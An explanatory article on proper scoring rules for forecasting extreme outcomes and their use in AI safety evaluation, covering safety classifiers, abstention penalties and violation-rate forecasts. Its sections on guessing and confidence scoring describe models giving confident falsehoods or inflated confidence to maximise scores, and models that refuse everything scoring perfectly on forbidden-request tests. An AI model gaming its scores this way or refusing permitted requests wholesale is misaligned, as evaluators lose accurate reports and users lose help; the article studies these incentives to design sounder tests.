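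The comparison has three forecasters. The perfect forecaster knows $\mu$ and reports the correct distribution around it. The unconditional forecaster doesn't know $\mu$ and always reports the overall distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The extremist knows $\mu$ but adds 2.5 to it every time.

To grade whole distributions, they used the logarithmic score and the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). A forecast distribution gives, for every level $z$, a probability $F(z)$ that the outcome will be no higher than $z$. Once the outcome $y$ is known, each of these is a yes-or-no forecast, which has a Brier score. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all levels:

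$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. A lower CRPS is better. For a forecaster who names a single value with certainty, the CRPS is the distance between that value and the outcome.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes | Logarithmic score, all cases | Logarithmic score, top 5% |
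|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist has by far the worst score over all cases. When Lerch and colleagues counted only the outcomes above 1.64, the top 5%, he had the best score under both rules.

The extremist wins because the highest outcomes are mostly due to luck. Outcomes above 1.64 average about 2.06. Only a third of the variation in outcomes comes from $\mu$, so in these cases $\mu$ averages a third of 2.06, or 0.69. The perfect forecaster's distribution is therefore centred about 1.4 too low, even though she made the best possible use of what anyone could know. The extremist's is centred at about 3.19, only 1.1 too high.

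The extremist's advantage disappears when outcomes are more predictable. If only a tenth of the variation were luck, the perfect forecaster would be about 0.2 too low on the top 5% of outcomes and the extremist 2.3 too high. A short calculation shows that the extremist's central forecasts have the lower squared error on these outcomes only if luck accounts for more than about 61% of the variation. Lerch and colleagues likewise found, using the CRPS and the logarithmic score, that the extremist won when most of the variation was luck and the perfect forecaster won when little of it was.

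The pass-fail formula has the same property. If every case is either sure to fail or sure to pass, then $p$ is 1 or 0 and $r^*$ equals $p$ for any positive weights. An honest forecaster would have given every failure a probability of 1, so the alarmist couldn't score better than her even on the failures alone.

Failures of deployed AI models are probably closer to the unpredictable end. A forecaster who correctly gave every GPT-5.4 reply a 0.063% chance of harassment, the real rate after release, would have a Brier score of 0.999 on the replies that did violate the policy, almost the worst possible. A forecaster who also read the conversations could do better, since some are riskier than others, but few ordinary conversations make a violation close to certain.

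### Weighting the levels

Caring more about extreme outcomes is reasonable, and there are ways to do it without rewarding exaggeration. Gneiting and Ranjan attach the weight to the level $z$ at which the evaluator checks the forecast, and not to the outcome $y$ that occurred. This gives the *threshold-weighted CRPS*:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\big(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

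scoringrules' *Weighted scoring rules*, part of the documentation for a forecast-evaluation software library, traces the idea to Matheson and Winkler, who introduced the CRPS in 1976 and remarked that an experimenter could give more weight to values of particular interest.

To apply it to floods, an evaluator first decides which water levels matter, such as those above 3 metres, and sets $w(z)$ to 1 there and 0 elsewhere. For every day, including the dry ones, she finds the forecast probability that the water would exceed each of those levels, then adds up the Brier scores. Each level has the same weight whether or not the water reached it, so $w_1 = w_0$ and reporting the honest probability gives the best expected score at every level.

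*Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024), a paper on AI weather forecasting, explains that the penalty is zero if both the forecast and the outcome stay below the threshold. The score penalizes forecasts that miss an extreme and forecasts of an extreme that never comes. With a single sharp threshold, it equals the ordinary CRPS computed after every forecast or observed value below the threshold is replaced with the threshold.

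In the simulation, a threshold of 1.64 restores the correct order.

| Forecaster | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Censored likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.018 | 0.164 |
| Unconditional | 0.019 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 0.575 | 2.205 |

The extremist is last again because his false alarms now count against him. But under the threshold-weighted CRPS, the perfect forecaster's score is only about a twentieth lower than the unconditional forecaster's, compared with about a fifth lower over the full range of levels.

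Lerch and colleagues also tried the method on real forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to mid-2011. Two of their four models predicted growth from its own past values, and two also used inflation, unemployment and interest rates. In each pair, one model assumed that the size of economic shocks was constant, and the other let both the size of shocks and the model's coefficients change over time. The table gives the CRPS of each model's forecasts for the current quarter. Weak quarters are those with growth below 0.1%, about a tenth of the total.

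| Model | All quarters | Weak quarters only | Threshold-weighted, all quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past growth, constant volatility | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.062 |
| Past growth, changing volatility | 0.292 | 0.659 | 0.052 |
| Four variables, constant volatility | 0.385 | 0.827 | 0.062 |
| Four variables, changing volatility | 0.359 | 0.798 | 0.059 |

The model that scores best over all quarters falls marginally behind the simplest one on the weak quarters. The gap is larger for forecasts four quarters ahead (0.970 against 0.870), probably because the constant-volatility models usually gave wider ranges, which score poorly in normal times and well in a slump. Threshold weighting puts the best overall model back in first place.

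When Lerch and colleagues scored only the quarters with high inflation, all four models appeared to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter. The simplest model's CRPS was 0.157 a year ahead and 0.214 for the current quarter. Forecasters don't normally know more about next year than about this quarter, so the selection almost certainly caused this result. Under threshold weighting, no model did better a year ahead.

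Scores for single-number forecasts are harder to repair, and Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to do it. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) later gave a method that weights regions of the variable while keeping honest forecasting optimal. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) describes applying this approach to temperatures, where a threshold-weighted squared error showed that human meteorologists predicted the extremes better than automated guidance did.

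### The censored likelihood score

The logarithmic score has its own repair. Diks and colleagues proposed the *censored likelihood score*, which for a threshold $t$ is

$$\text{CSL}(F, y) = \begin{cases} -\log f(y) & \text{if } y \ge t, \\ -\log F(t) & \text{if } y < t. \end{cases}$$

If the outcome is extreme, meaning above a set threshold, the forecaster gets the usual logarithmic score, which depends on the density she put at that exact outcome. Otherwise, her score depends only on the total probability she put below the threshold. An alarmist who put almost all his probability above the threshold therefore gets a very poor score in every ordinary case.

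*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) splits the score into two logarithmic scores, one for whether the outcome crossed the threshold and one, applied only if it did, for how far past it went. An evaluator who uses only the second can't penalise a forecaster for getting the chance of a disaster wrong. Someone who expects a flood every day would get the same score as someone who expects one every century, if they agreed on how deep floods are.

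An example in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) shows how the choice of score can change which forecaster ranks higher. Jim draws one ball from a vase of six and wins a car if it is silver. The vase holds one silver, two orange and three blue balls, but Jim and his friend Pam don't know this. Jim thinks it holds one silver, four orange and one blue, while Pam thinks it holds two silver, one orange and three blue. The table gives their expected logarithmic scores.

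| What the evaluator scores | Jim | Pam |
|---|---|---|
| The exact colour, all draws | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| Silver draws only | 1.79 | 1.10 |
| Silver or not silver, all draws | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Pam has the better score over all colours because she is right about the blue balls, which are half the total. She also wins on the silver draws alone, because she overstates the chance of silver. But Jim gets the chance of winning the car exactly right, and only the censored score in the last row gives him credit for it. De Punder and colleagues use the example to argue that an unweighted score can mislead when only some outcomes matter.

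### Weights that the forecaster could have known

An evaluator can also keep a proper rule and weight some cases more heavily, as long as the weights depend only on what the forecaster knew when she made her forecast. For example, the evaluator might count a conversation about self-harm ten times as heavily as one about cooking. A self-harm conversation then has a weight of 10 whether or not the model fails in it, so $w_1$ equals $w_0$ and the formula gives $r^* = p$. Self-harm conversations now have more influence on the average score, and honest forecasts still do best.

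The forecaster, as well as the evaluator, must know the feature beforehand. Suppose the evaluator selects prompts that an older model failed but doesn't tell the forecaster. The hard-case set contains 40% of the prompts that the new model will fail and 10% of those it will pass, so from the forecaster's point of view, failures have four times the weight of passes. If her honest forecast for a typical prompt is 5%, the failure rate in the set will be about 17%, and she will look complacent next to someone who exaggerates the risk.

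If she knows that the older model failed a prompt, her honest forecast for that prompt will be about 17%, and the evaluator can score her fairly on the hard-case set. Telling everyone how the set was built makes it a fair test of forecasters, but it can still reverse the ranking of two models.

### Does weighting help to find the better forecaster?

Proper weighting removes the reward for exaggeration, but it doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell which of two forecasters is better. Lerch and colleagues base their argument on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem about the best way to choose between two hypotheses.

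Suppose that one of two forecast densities, $f_0$ and $f_1$, is the true one, and that the evaluator has $n$ independent outcomes. The lemma says that the most powerful test, meaning the one most likely to detect that $f_1$ is true for a given risk of falsely rejecting $f_0$, compares the probability that each density gave to the data. It picks $f_1$ when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{f_1(y_t)}{f_0(y_t)} > k.$$

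The cut-off $k$ depends on how much risk of a false rejection the evaluator accepts. Each term in the sum is the difference between the two forecasters' logarithmic scores on one outcome, so the sum is the difference between their total scores. The plain logarithmic score therefore makes the best possible use of the data, and a score that ignores details of the ordinary outcomes can only lose information.

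In practice, evaluators don't know $k$ exactly and use approximate tests, such as the Diebold-Mariano test, which divides the average difference in scores by its estimated standard error. Lerch and colleagues ran this test on data from a normal distribution, comparing the correct forecast with a competitor that had the same mean and variance but heavier tails. At extreme thresholds, the plain logarithmic score identified the correct forecast much more often than the weighted scores did.

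The lemma applies only if one of the forecasts is exactly right, which real forecasts rarely are. Lerch and colleagues therefore compared pairs of forecasts that were both wrong and differed only above zero, with 100 outcomes per test. When the true distribution had a light upper tail, raising the threshold helped the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score identify the better forecast. When the upper tail was heavy, raising the threshold made both scores less reliable, until they almost never chose the better forecast and increasingly chose the worse one.

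If no outcome in the sample exceeds the threshold, a threshold-weighted score depends only on how much probability each forecaster put above it, and the forecaster who put less there scores better. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.5% per test, and one forecaster says 0.5% while another says 0.01%. In 100 tests there is a 61% chance that no catastrophe happens, in which case the forecaster who said 0.01% gets the better score. Threshold weighting prevents alarmists from winning on a selected sample, but a forecaster who underestimates the risk can still win when the sample is small.

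Garratt (2016) raised this weakness in *Discussion of "Forecasters's Dilemma"*, a response at a European Central Bank workshop, and asked whether the size of the threshold deserved more attention. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) addresses it by choosing a tail that contains enough outcomes to evaluate. This makes the score more reliable, but it also includes less extreme events.

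De Punder and colleagues defend weighting by extending the lemma. They prove that a test based on the censored likelihood is the most powerful one if the evaluator cares only whether a forecast is right within a region of interest and has no view about what happens outside it. This doesn't contradict Lerch and colleagues, because the original lemma applies when the evaluator is choosing between two complete distributions. Ordinary outcomes are then evidence about which distribution is correct, and therefore about the extremes too. In Pam's case, though, accuracy about blue balls was no evidence of accuracy about silver ones.

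The choice therefore depends on whether skill at forecasting ordinary outcomes carries over to severe ones. That skill probably does carry over for a flood model that uses the same physics for small and large floods. It is less clear for AI failures, since someone who predicts rude replies well may be unable to predict whether a model will delete a company's data.

Very rare events are a problem for every proper score. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is one in a million and a forecaster says one in two million. Her expected Brier score is only 0.00000000000025 worse than if she had given the true chance, a difference no realistic sample could detect. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) discusses a general version of this problem, which is that for any proper score, weighted or not, some forecasts with the wrong tail behaviour have expected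 scores arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

They still consider proper scores useful for ranking imperfect forecasts. To check the tail, they propose separate tests of whether outcomes cross a high threshold as often as forecast, and whether those that cross it are as severe as forecast. A forecaster can pass either test and fail the other.

### A safety classifier tested only on harmful requests

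A *safety classifier* is a program that estimates the probability that a request to a model is harmful, so that the developer can block requests whose probability is above some cut-off. The outcome it forecasts is whether the request is harmful. Testing a classifier only on harmful requests therefore selects cases by their outcome, even though it sounds like choosing a topic.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the developer is choosing between three classifiers.

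| Classifier | Harmful requests blocked (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | 90 | 99 |
| Jumpy | 95 | 1,980 |
| Flags everything | 100 | 9,900 |

On the harmful requests alone, the classifier that flags everything gets a perfect Brier score of 0, just like the alarmist, because it gives every request a probability of 1. The jumpy classifier comes second and the precise one last. A developer who reported only the share of harmful requests blocked would have to rank the flag-everything classifier first, even though nobody could run a useful service with it. If the developer tested only for wrongly blocked harmless requests, a classifier that never blocks anything would be perfect instead.

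Developers are right to worry more about missed harmful requests than about false alarms. They can allow for this by weighting each kind of error and counting both. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted error totals are 1,099 for the precise classifier, 2,480 for the jumpy one and 9,900 for the one that flags everything. The precise classifier has a lower total than the jumpy one unless a miss is more than about 376 times as bad.

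The relative harm of a miss and a wrongly blocked request should also determine the cut-off. If a miss is 100 times as bad, blocking is the better choice whenever the probability of harm is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. A developer who cares a lot about misses can therefore block requests at a low probability of harm and still require accurate probabilities from the classifier. Giving harmful cases extra weight during scoring as well would count the same concern twice.

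A test that includes some harmless requests can still reward exaggerated forecasts. Suppose the developer tests on all 100 harmful requests and a random 100 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A harmful request is then 99 times as likely as a harmless one to enter the test. The best report for a request with a true 5% chance of being harmful is then 84%, by the formula. The developer can correct this by counting each harmless request in the sample 99 times, which restores the proportions in the original 10,000. The sample also has to include harmless requests that look suspicious, and if it includes only a few, the estimate of false alarms will be noisy.

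A developer might save effort by having reviewers label only the requests that the classifier scored above, say, 80%. Lerch and colleagues consider it safe to select cases by the forecast, because an honest forecast should still match the observed frequencies within any group selected this way. About 80% of the requests scored at about 80% should turn out to be harmful, for example, and reviewers can check this. But they would never see the harmful requests that the classifier scored at 2%. A developer who ranked classifiers by their total penalty on the labelled requests would also favour one that rarely gave a score above 80%, since few of its forecasts would be penalised. To compare classifiers, reviewers need to label the same random sample of requests for all of them, including requests that none of them flagged.

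## How do proper scoring rules apply to pass-fail and graded safety tests?

A proper scoring rule scores stated probabilities. A bare pass rate involves no forecast, so the term "proper" doesn't apply to it. Safety testing can also involve forecasts, and then it matters whose forecast the rule scores.

| Forecaster | Probability it states | What settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The model under test | That its own answer is correct | The mark the answer gets |
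| A safety classifier | That a request or response is harmful | A judge's label |
| An evaluator | That a new model will fail in a given reply | The model's replies after release |

A model that often fails can still forecast its own failures well, so a good score in the first row does not imply a low failure rate.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Suppose someone asks a model for the maximum safe dose of a medicine, and the model has a 30% chance of getting it right. The safest reply is "I don't know". But most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. Under this rule, guessing has the higher average score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

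Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame this marking for much of the confident falsehood that models still produce after developers have tried to train it away. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

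Right-or-wrong marking can also put two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A answers all of 100 questions and gets 25 right. Model B gets 23 right and 27 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 50. A has the higher accuracy, 25% against 23%, although it gave 75 wrong answers to B's 27. Subtracting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put B ahead.

Tests made up only of forbidden requests have the opposite bias, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

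### Credit for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in the question itself, what a wrong answer costs. The evaluator picks a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right should answer when its expected score is above zero:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0.$$

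Multiplying by $1-t$ turns the left-hand side into $p(1-t) - (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p - t$. Answering therefore raises the expected score exactly when $p > t$.

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2 points. The formula gives 3, and a cost of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

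*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the rule above multiplied by $1-t$, so a correct answer earns $1-t$ points and a wrong one loses $t$. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. The paper notes that this incentive doesn't ensure that the model knows its own chance of being right.

With a single threshold, the rule that gives credit for abstaining is proper but not strictly proper. A model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both do best by answering at a threshold of 0.75, so the evaluator learns only which side of the threshold the model's confidence is on. To learn more without committing to one threshold, an evaluator can ask the model for its confidence $r$, apply the rule at every threshold from 0 to 1, and average the results. The model counts as answering at every threshold below $r$. In the rescaled version, a correct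 answer then averages $r - r^2/2$ and a wrong one $-r^2/2$. In both cases, the average equals minus half the Brier score, plus half a point if the answer was correct.

### Do models follow the stated penalty?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, running Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple way of reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, this cut errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the penalty, the method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where it chose the better of the two answers and never abstained.

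The four models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the extra step, all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Smaller models hardly responded to the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions. Some prompts also included a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

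| Prompt | No threshold stated | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a large effect, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost none. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at the stricter threshold. A reader who saw only the 91% might conclude that the models were careful because mistakes were heavily penalized.

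Moon's estimates are evidence against one explanation for the abstentions, that the models thought nearly all their answers were more likely wrong than right. If they had thought so, abstaining at every threshold would have been correct. Moon asked each model separately for the probability that its answer was right and corrected those probabilities using the known answers. At a threshold of 0.5, the models would have answered 46% of the questions if they had followed the corrected probabilities, and 71% of those answers were right.

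Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so they needed no self-knowledge and only had to compare that probability with the threshold. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

Training helped somewhat. Moon trained one of the models to apply thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and it then answered more questions at 0.5 than at 0.3, though a higher threshold should lead to fewer answers. Training on four thresholds mostly fixed this. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the question raised the share of questions the model answered at 0.75 from almost nothing to 93%.

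Moon worked alone and tested small models on short factual questions only, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also provides evidence that models do use their confidence. In all four models it tested, the model's stated confidence helped to predict whether it would abstain.

Alternatively, the model can answer every question while software withholds the answers whose stated probability is below the threshold. In Moon's test, this clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5, but the advantage at 0.75 was too small to be sure of. The method also depends on having the right data to correct the stated probabilities. When Moon based the correction on one set of questions and applied it to another, the method scored worse at 0.75 than answering nothing.

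An evaluator who gives credit for abstaining should also check which questions the model declines. *I-CALM* (2026) asks the model for its best guess after each abstention, so the evaluator can count how many of the model's would-be errors it withheld and how many of its correct answers it gave. A model that always abstains withholds every error and every correct answer.

### Why a linear confidence score is improper

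Some tests ask the model to report its confidence instead of deciding whether to answer. The most obvious scoring rule gives more points for higher confidence when the answer is right and deducts the same number when it is wrong. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried such a rule in *REHEARSE*. For a question with $k$ options, a model that reports confidence $r$ gains $r - 1/k$ if it is right and loses $r - 1/k$ if it is wrong. They write that such rules "are still strictly proper".

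They aren't. If the model's true chance of being right is $p$, its expected score is

$$p\left(r - \tfrac{1}{k}\right) - (1-p)\left(r - \tfrac{1}{k}\right) = \left(r - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)(2p - 1).$$

This is linear in $r$, so the best report is the highest one allowed if $p$ is above one half and the lowest if $p$ is below one half. The same happens with any rule whose gain and loss are equal at each level of confidence, because the expected score is the gain multiplied by $2p-1$.

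Fang and colleagues' main rule is logarithmic and gives $\log_2(kr)$ points for a correct answer and $\log_2\big(k(1-r)/(k-1)\big)$ for a wrong one. Their proof that this rule is strictly proper is sound. The table compares the two rules on a four-option question, where their method allows reports from 25% to 99%.

| True chance of being right | Report | Expected linear score | Expected logarithmic score |
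|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% (honest) | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 99% | 0.15 | −1.30 |
| 40% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% (honest) | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 99% | −0.15 | −2.94 |

Under the linear rule, a model that is right 60% of the time doubles its expected score by claiming to be 99% sure. A developer who trained a model on this score should expect it to learn to report a confidence of either 25% or 99%.

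Fang and colleagues found that the choice of rule made little difference. The logarithmic rule did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, but the average gap in calibration error (the typical distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was only 0.011. They conclude that a team can use whichever proper rule is more convenient.

A better explanation is probably that the method involves no training, so nothing pushes the model to maximise the score. The model plays 50 rounds of a quiz, and each new prompt then starts with the model's record, which includes its running accuracy, its average confidence and a label such as "overconfident". The model can respond to that label whether or not the points beside it came from a proper rule.

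### A classifier's probabilities

Developers often judge a safety classifier only by what it blocks and what it lets through at some cut-off. Suppose two classifiers screen the same 1,000 requests, and both flag the same 100 at a cut-off of 50%. Of those 100, 80 are harmful, as are 10 of the other 900. The classifiers make identical decisions but assign different probabilities.

| Classifier | Probability for flagged requests | Probability for the rest | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
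|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 80% | 1% | 0.026 | 0.105 |
| Extreme | 99% | 0.1% | 0.030 | 0.163 |

The moderate classifier scores better under both rules because its probabilities are close to the real shares of harmful requests, 80% and 1.1%. This matters when the developer wants a different cut-off. If missing a harmful request is 200 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block anything with a probability above about 0.5%. The moderate classifier would then block the remaining 900 requests too. That is the right choice here, because it causes 890 false alarms but avoids 10 misses, which are as bad as 2,000 false alarms. The extreme classifier would let all 900 through.

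*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends using accuracy only as a sanity check for forecasts, because it doesn't reward honest probabilities. The paper also shows that mistaken labels can stop a proper rule from being strictly proper. If a judge gives the wrong label with probability $\varepsilon$, a request whose true chance of being harmful is $p$ gets the label "harmful" with probability $p + \varepsilon(1-2p)$. With a 2% error rate, a request with a 0.1% chance of being harmful has about a 2.1% chance of being labeled harmful, and reporting that higher number gets the best expected score. The rule is still proper for forecasting the judge's label, but for rare harms that can be very different from forecasting whether the request is harmful.

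The test also has to include harmless requests, since a classifier that flags everything looks perfect on harmful ones alone.

### An evaluator's forecast of a failure rate

Evaluators usually forecast a new model's violation rate. In March, for example, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.4 would produce 46.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. Evaluators can grade such a forecast with a proper rule by treating the rate as the probability of a violation in each reply and scoring a random sample of all replies. The real rate was 63.4. Over 100,000 replies, the March forecast's total logarithmic score would be about 2.7 points worse than if it had predicted exactly 63.4. A forecast that repeated GPT-5.2's rate of 56.0 would have been only about 0.5 points worse.

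An uncertain evaluator also needs to know how people will score her forecast before she chooses a number. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the true violation rate is 10 per 100,000 and a 40% chance that it is 100. Under the logarithmic or Brier score for each reply, her best forecast is the average, 46. If people instead score her by the factor by which she misses the true rate, her best forecast is the median, 10. Both forecasts honestly reflect her beliefs, but a developer planning for the expected number of violations needs the average.

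Averaging Brier scores across common and rare failures can also hide skill at predicting the rare ones. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 50 questions with a 50% chance of "yes" and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others gets a Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but is somewhat better than chance on the others gets about 0.1 and ranks higher. If an evaluator's forecasts cover both borderline rudeness and rare catastrophic failures, the average Brier score will mostly reflect how well the evaluator predicts rudeness.

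Proper scoring rules reward honesty on average, but they don't guarantee that the honest forecaster comes first. Suppose one change to a new model is equally likely to raise the failure rates in every category or lower them all. An honest evaluator gives a 50% chance of a rise in each category and gets a Brier score of 0.25. One rival gives 90% in every category and another gives 10%. Whichever way the rates move, one rival scores 0.01 and the other 0.81, so the honest evaluator never wins, even though each rival's expected score is 0.41, much worse than hers. Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem in forecasting contests and recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, which for safety forecasts would mean several launches.

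### The ranked probability score

The tests so far have used only two marks, such as right or wrong, or harmful or harmless. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring ignores how bad an error is. A graded test records severity, so a forecast for it has to give a probability for each level of severity.

The *ranked probability score* (RPS) is the usual proper rule for ordered levels. For $K$ levels, let $F_k$ be the forecast probability that the result will be at level $k$ or lower, and let $y$ be the level that occurs. Then

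$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big(F_k - \mathbb{1}\{y \le k\}\big)^2.$$

The ranked probability score is the CRPS for a scale with a few levels. With three levels (acceptable, minor harm and severe harm), it adds two Brier scores, one for whether the response will be acceptable and one for whether it will avoid severe harm. Both Brier scores are proper, so their sum is too.

Suppose the response turns out to be severe. The table compares three forecasts, with the probabilities in the order acceptable, minor and severe.

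| Forecast | Logarithmic score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.92 | 0.5² + 0.6² = 0.61 |
| (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) | 0.92 | 0.1² + 0.6² = 0.37 |
| (0, 0.7, 0.3) | 1.20 | 0² + 0.7² = 0.49 |

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to what happened, so the top two forecasts tie. The RPS is better for the middle one because that forecast has most of its remaining probability on minor harm, which is closer to severe harm than an acceptable response is. The top forecaster may still have been right to report her probabilities. If (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) were the true probabilities, reporting them would give a better average RPS (0.49) than reporting (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) would (0.65).

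A distance-sensitive scoring rule is useful when a forecast close to the true grade would have led to nearly the right action. If a company has a person review any conversation likely to be harmful, a severe case forecast as minor harm gets reviewed, but one forecast as "acceptable" doesn't.

It is a drawback when the decision depends only on the chance of severe harm. In the table, severe harm occurred, yet the forecast that gave it a 30% chance has a better RPS than the one in the top row, which gave it 40%. An evaluator deciding whether to block a release over severe failures should score only the probability of severe harm, using the Brier or logarithmic score. Or she can multiply each term of the RPS by a weight chosen in advance, with more weight on the boundary between minor and severe harm. This is threshold weighting again, and the score stays proper.

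The RPS is also unsuitable for categories without an order, such as fraud, self-harm and hate speech, because a forecaster's score would depend on the order in which the evaluator listed them.

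## Does a better proper score mean a better model?

The logarithmic score and the ranked probability score put the three severity forecasts above in different orders, although both rules are proper. Under a proper rule, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes, but the order of two forecasters who are both wrong can still change from one proper rule to another.

Suppose a model fails in 1% of conversations. Forecaster A always predicts a 0% chance of failure, and forecaster B always predicts 15%.

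| Forecast | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0 | 0.0100 | infinite |
| B: 15% | 0.0295 | 0.180 |
| The true rate: 1% | 0.0099 | 0.056 |

A leads under the Brier score, but B leads under the logarithmic score because A gave zero probability to something that happened. Someone who reported the true rate would beat both under either rule.

B's lead depends on A reporting exactly zero. If A had reported one in a million, its logarithmic score would be 0.138, and A would lead under both rules. B would regain its lead only if A reported less than about one in 65 million. The ranking can therefore depend on how the scoring software handles very small probabilities. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, replace any probability below 0.1% with 0.1%. With that floor, A's logarithmic score is 0.070 and A comes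 first under both rules.

Scoring rules can also rank forecasters differently when none of them ever assigns a probability of zero. According to *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), Merkle and Steyvers ranked forecasters by the Brier and logarithmic scores in 2013 and found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the two rankings. *ScoringBench* also compared models that predict numbers from tables of data, using 101 datasets, and the rankings again changed with the scoring rule.

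### When one forecaster wins under every rule

There are infinitely many proper rules, but for yes-or-no events they all have the same ingredients. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, explain that every proper rule is a weighted average of very simple ones, each tied to a threshold $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Think of a manager who delays a launch whenever the forecast probability of failure $x$ is above $\theta$. An unnecessary delay costs her $\theta$, and a failure she did not act on costs $1-\theta$:

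$$S_\theta(x,y) = \begin{cases} \theta & \text{if } y = 0 \text{ and } x > \theta, \\ 1-\theta & \text{if } y = 1 \text{ and } x \le \theta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A proper rule adds up these costs over all thresholds, with a weight $h(\theta)$ for each:

$$S(x,y) = \int_0^1 S_\theta(x,y)\,h(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, $h(\theta) = 2$. The logarithmic score uses the weight $h(\theta) = 1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches 0 or 1. The table shows the losses that managers with different thresholds incur when they rely on forecaster A or B.

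| Threshold | Average cost of relying on A | Average cost of relying on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.00995 | 0.00495 |
| 5% | 0.0095 | 0.0495 |
| 50% | 0.005 | 0.005 |

A manager with a threshold below 1% considers a missed failure more than 99 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. She should always delay, but only B's forecast makes her do so. A manager with a threshold between 1% and 15% should not delay, but B's forecast makes her delay anyway. At 15% or above, a manager never delays under either forecast. A does better over the wider range, so A wins when all thresholds count equally. B wins under the logarithmic score because that score puts so much weight on the thresholds nearest zero.

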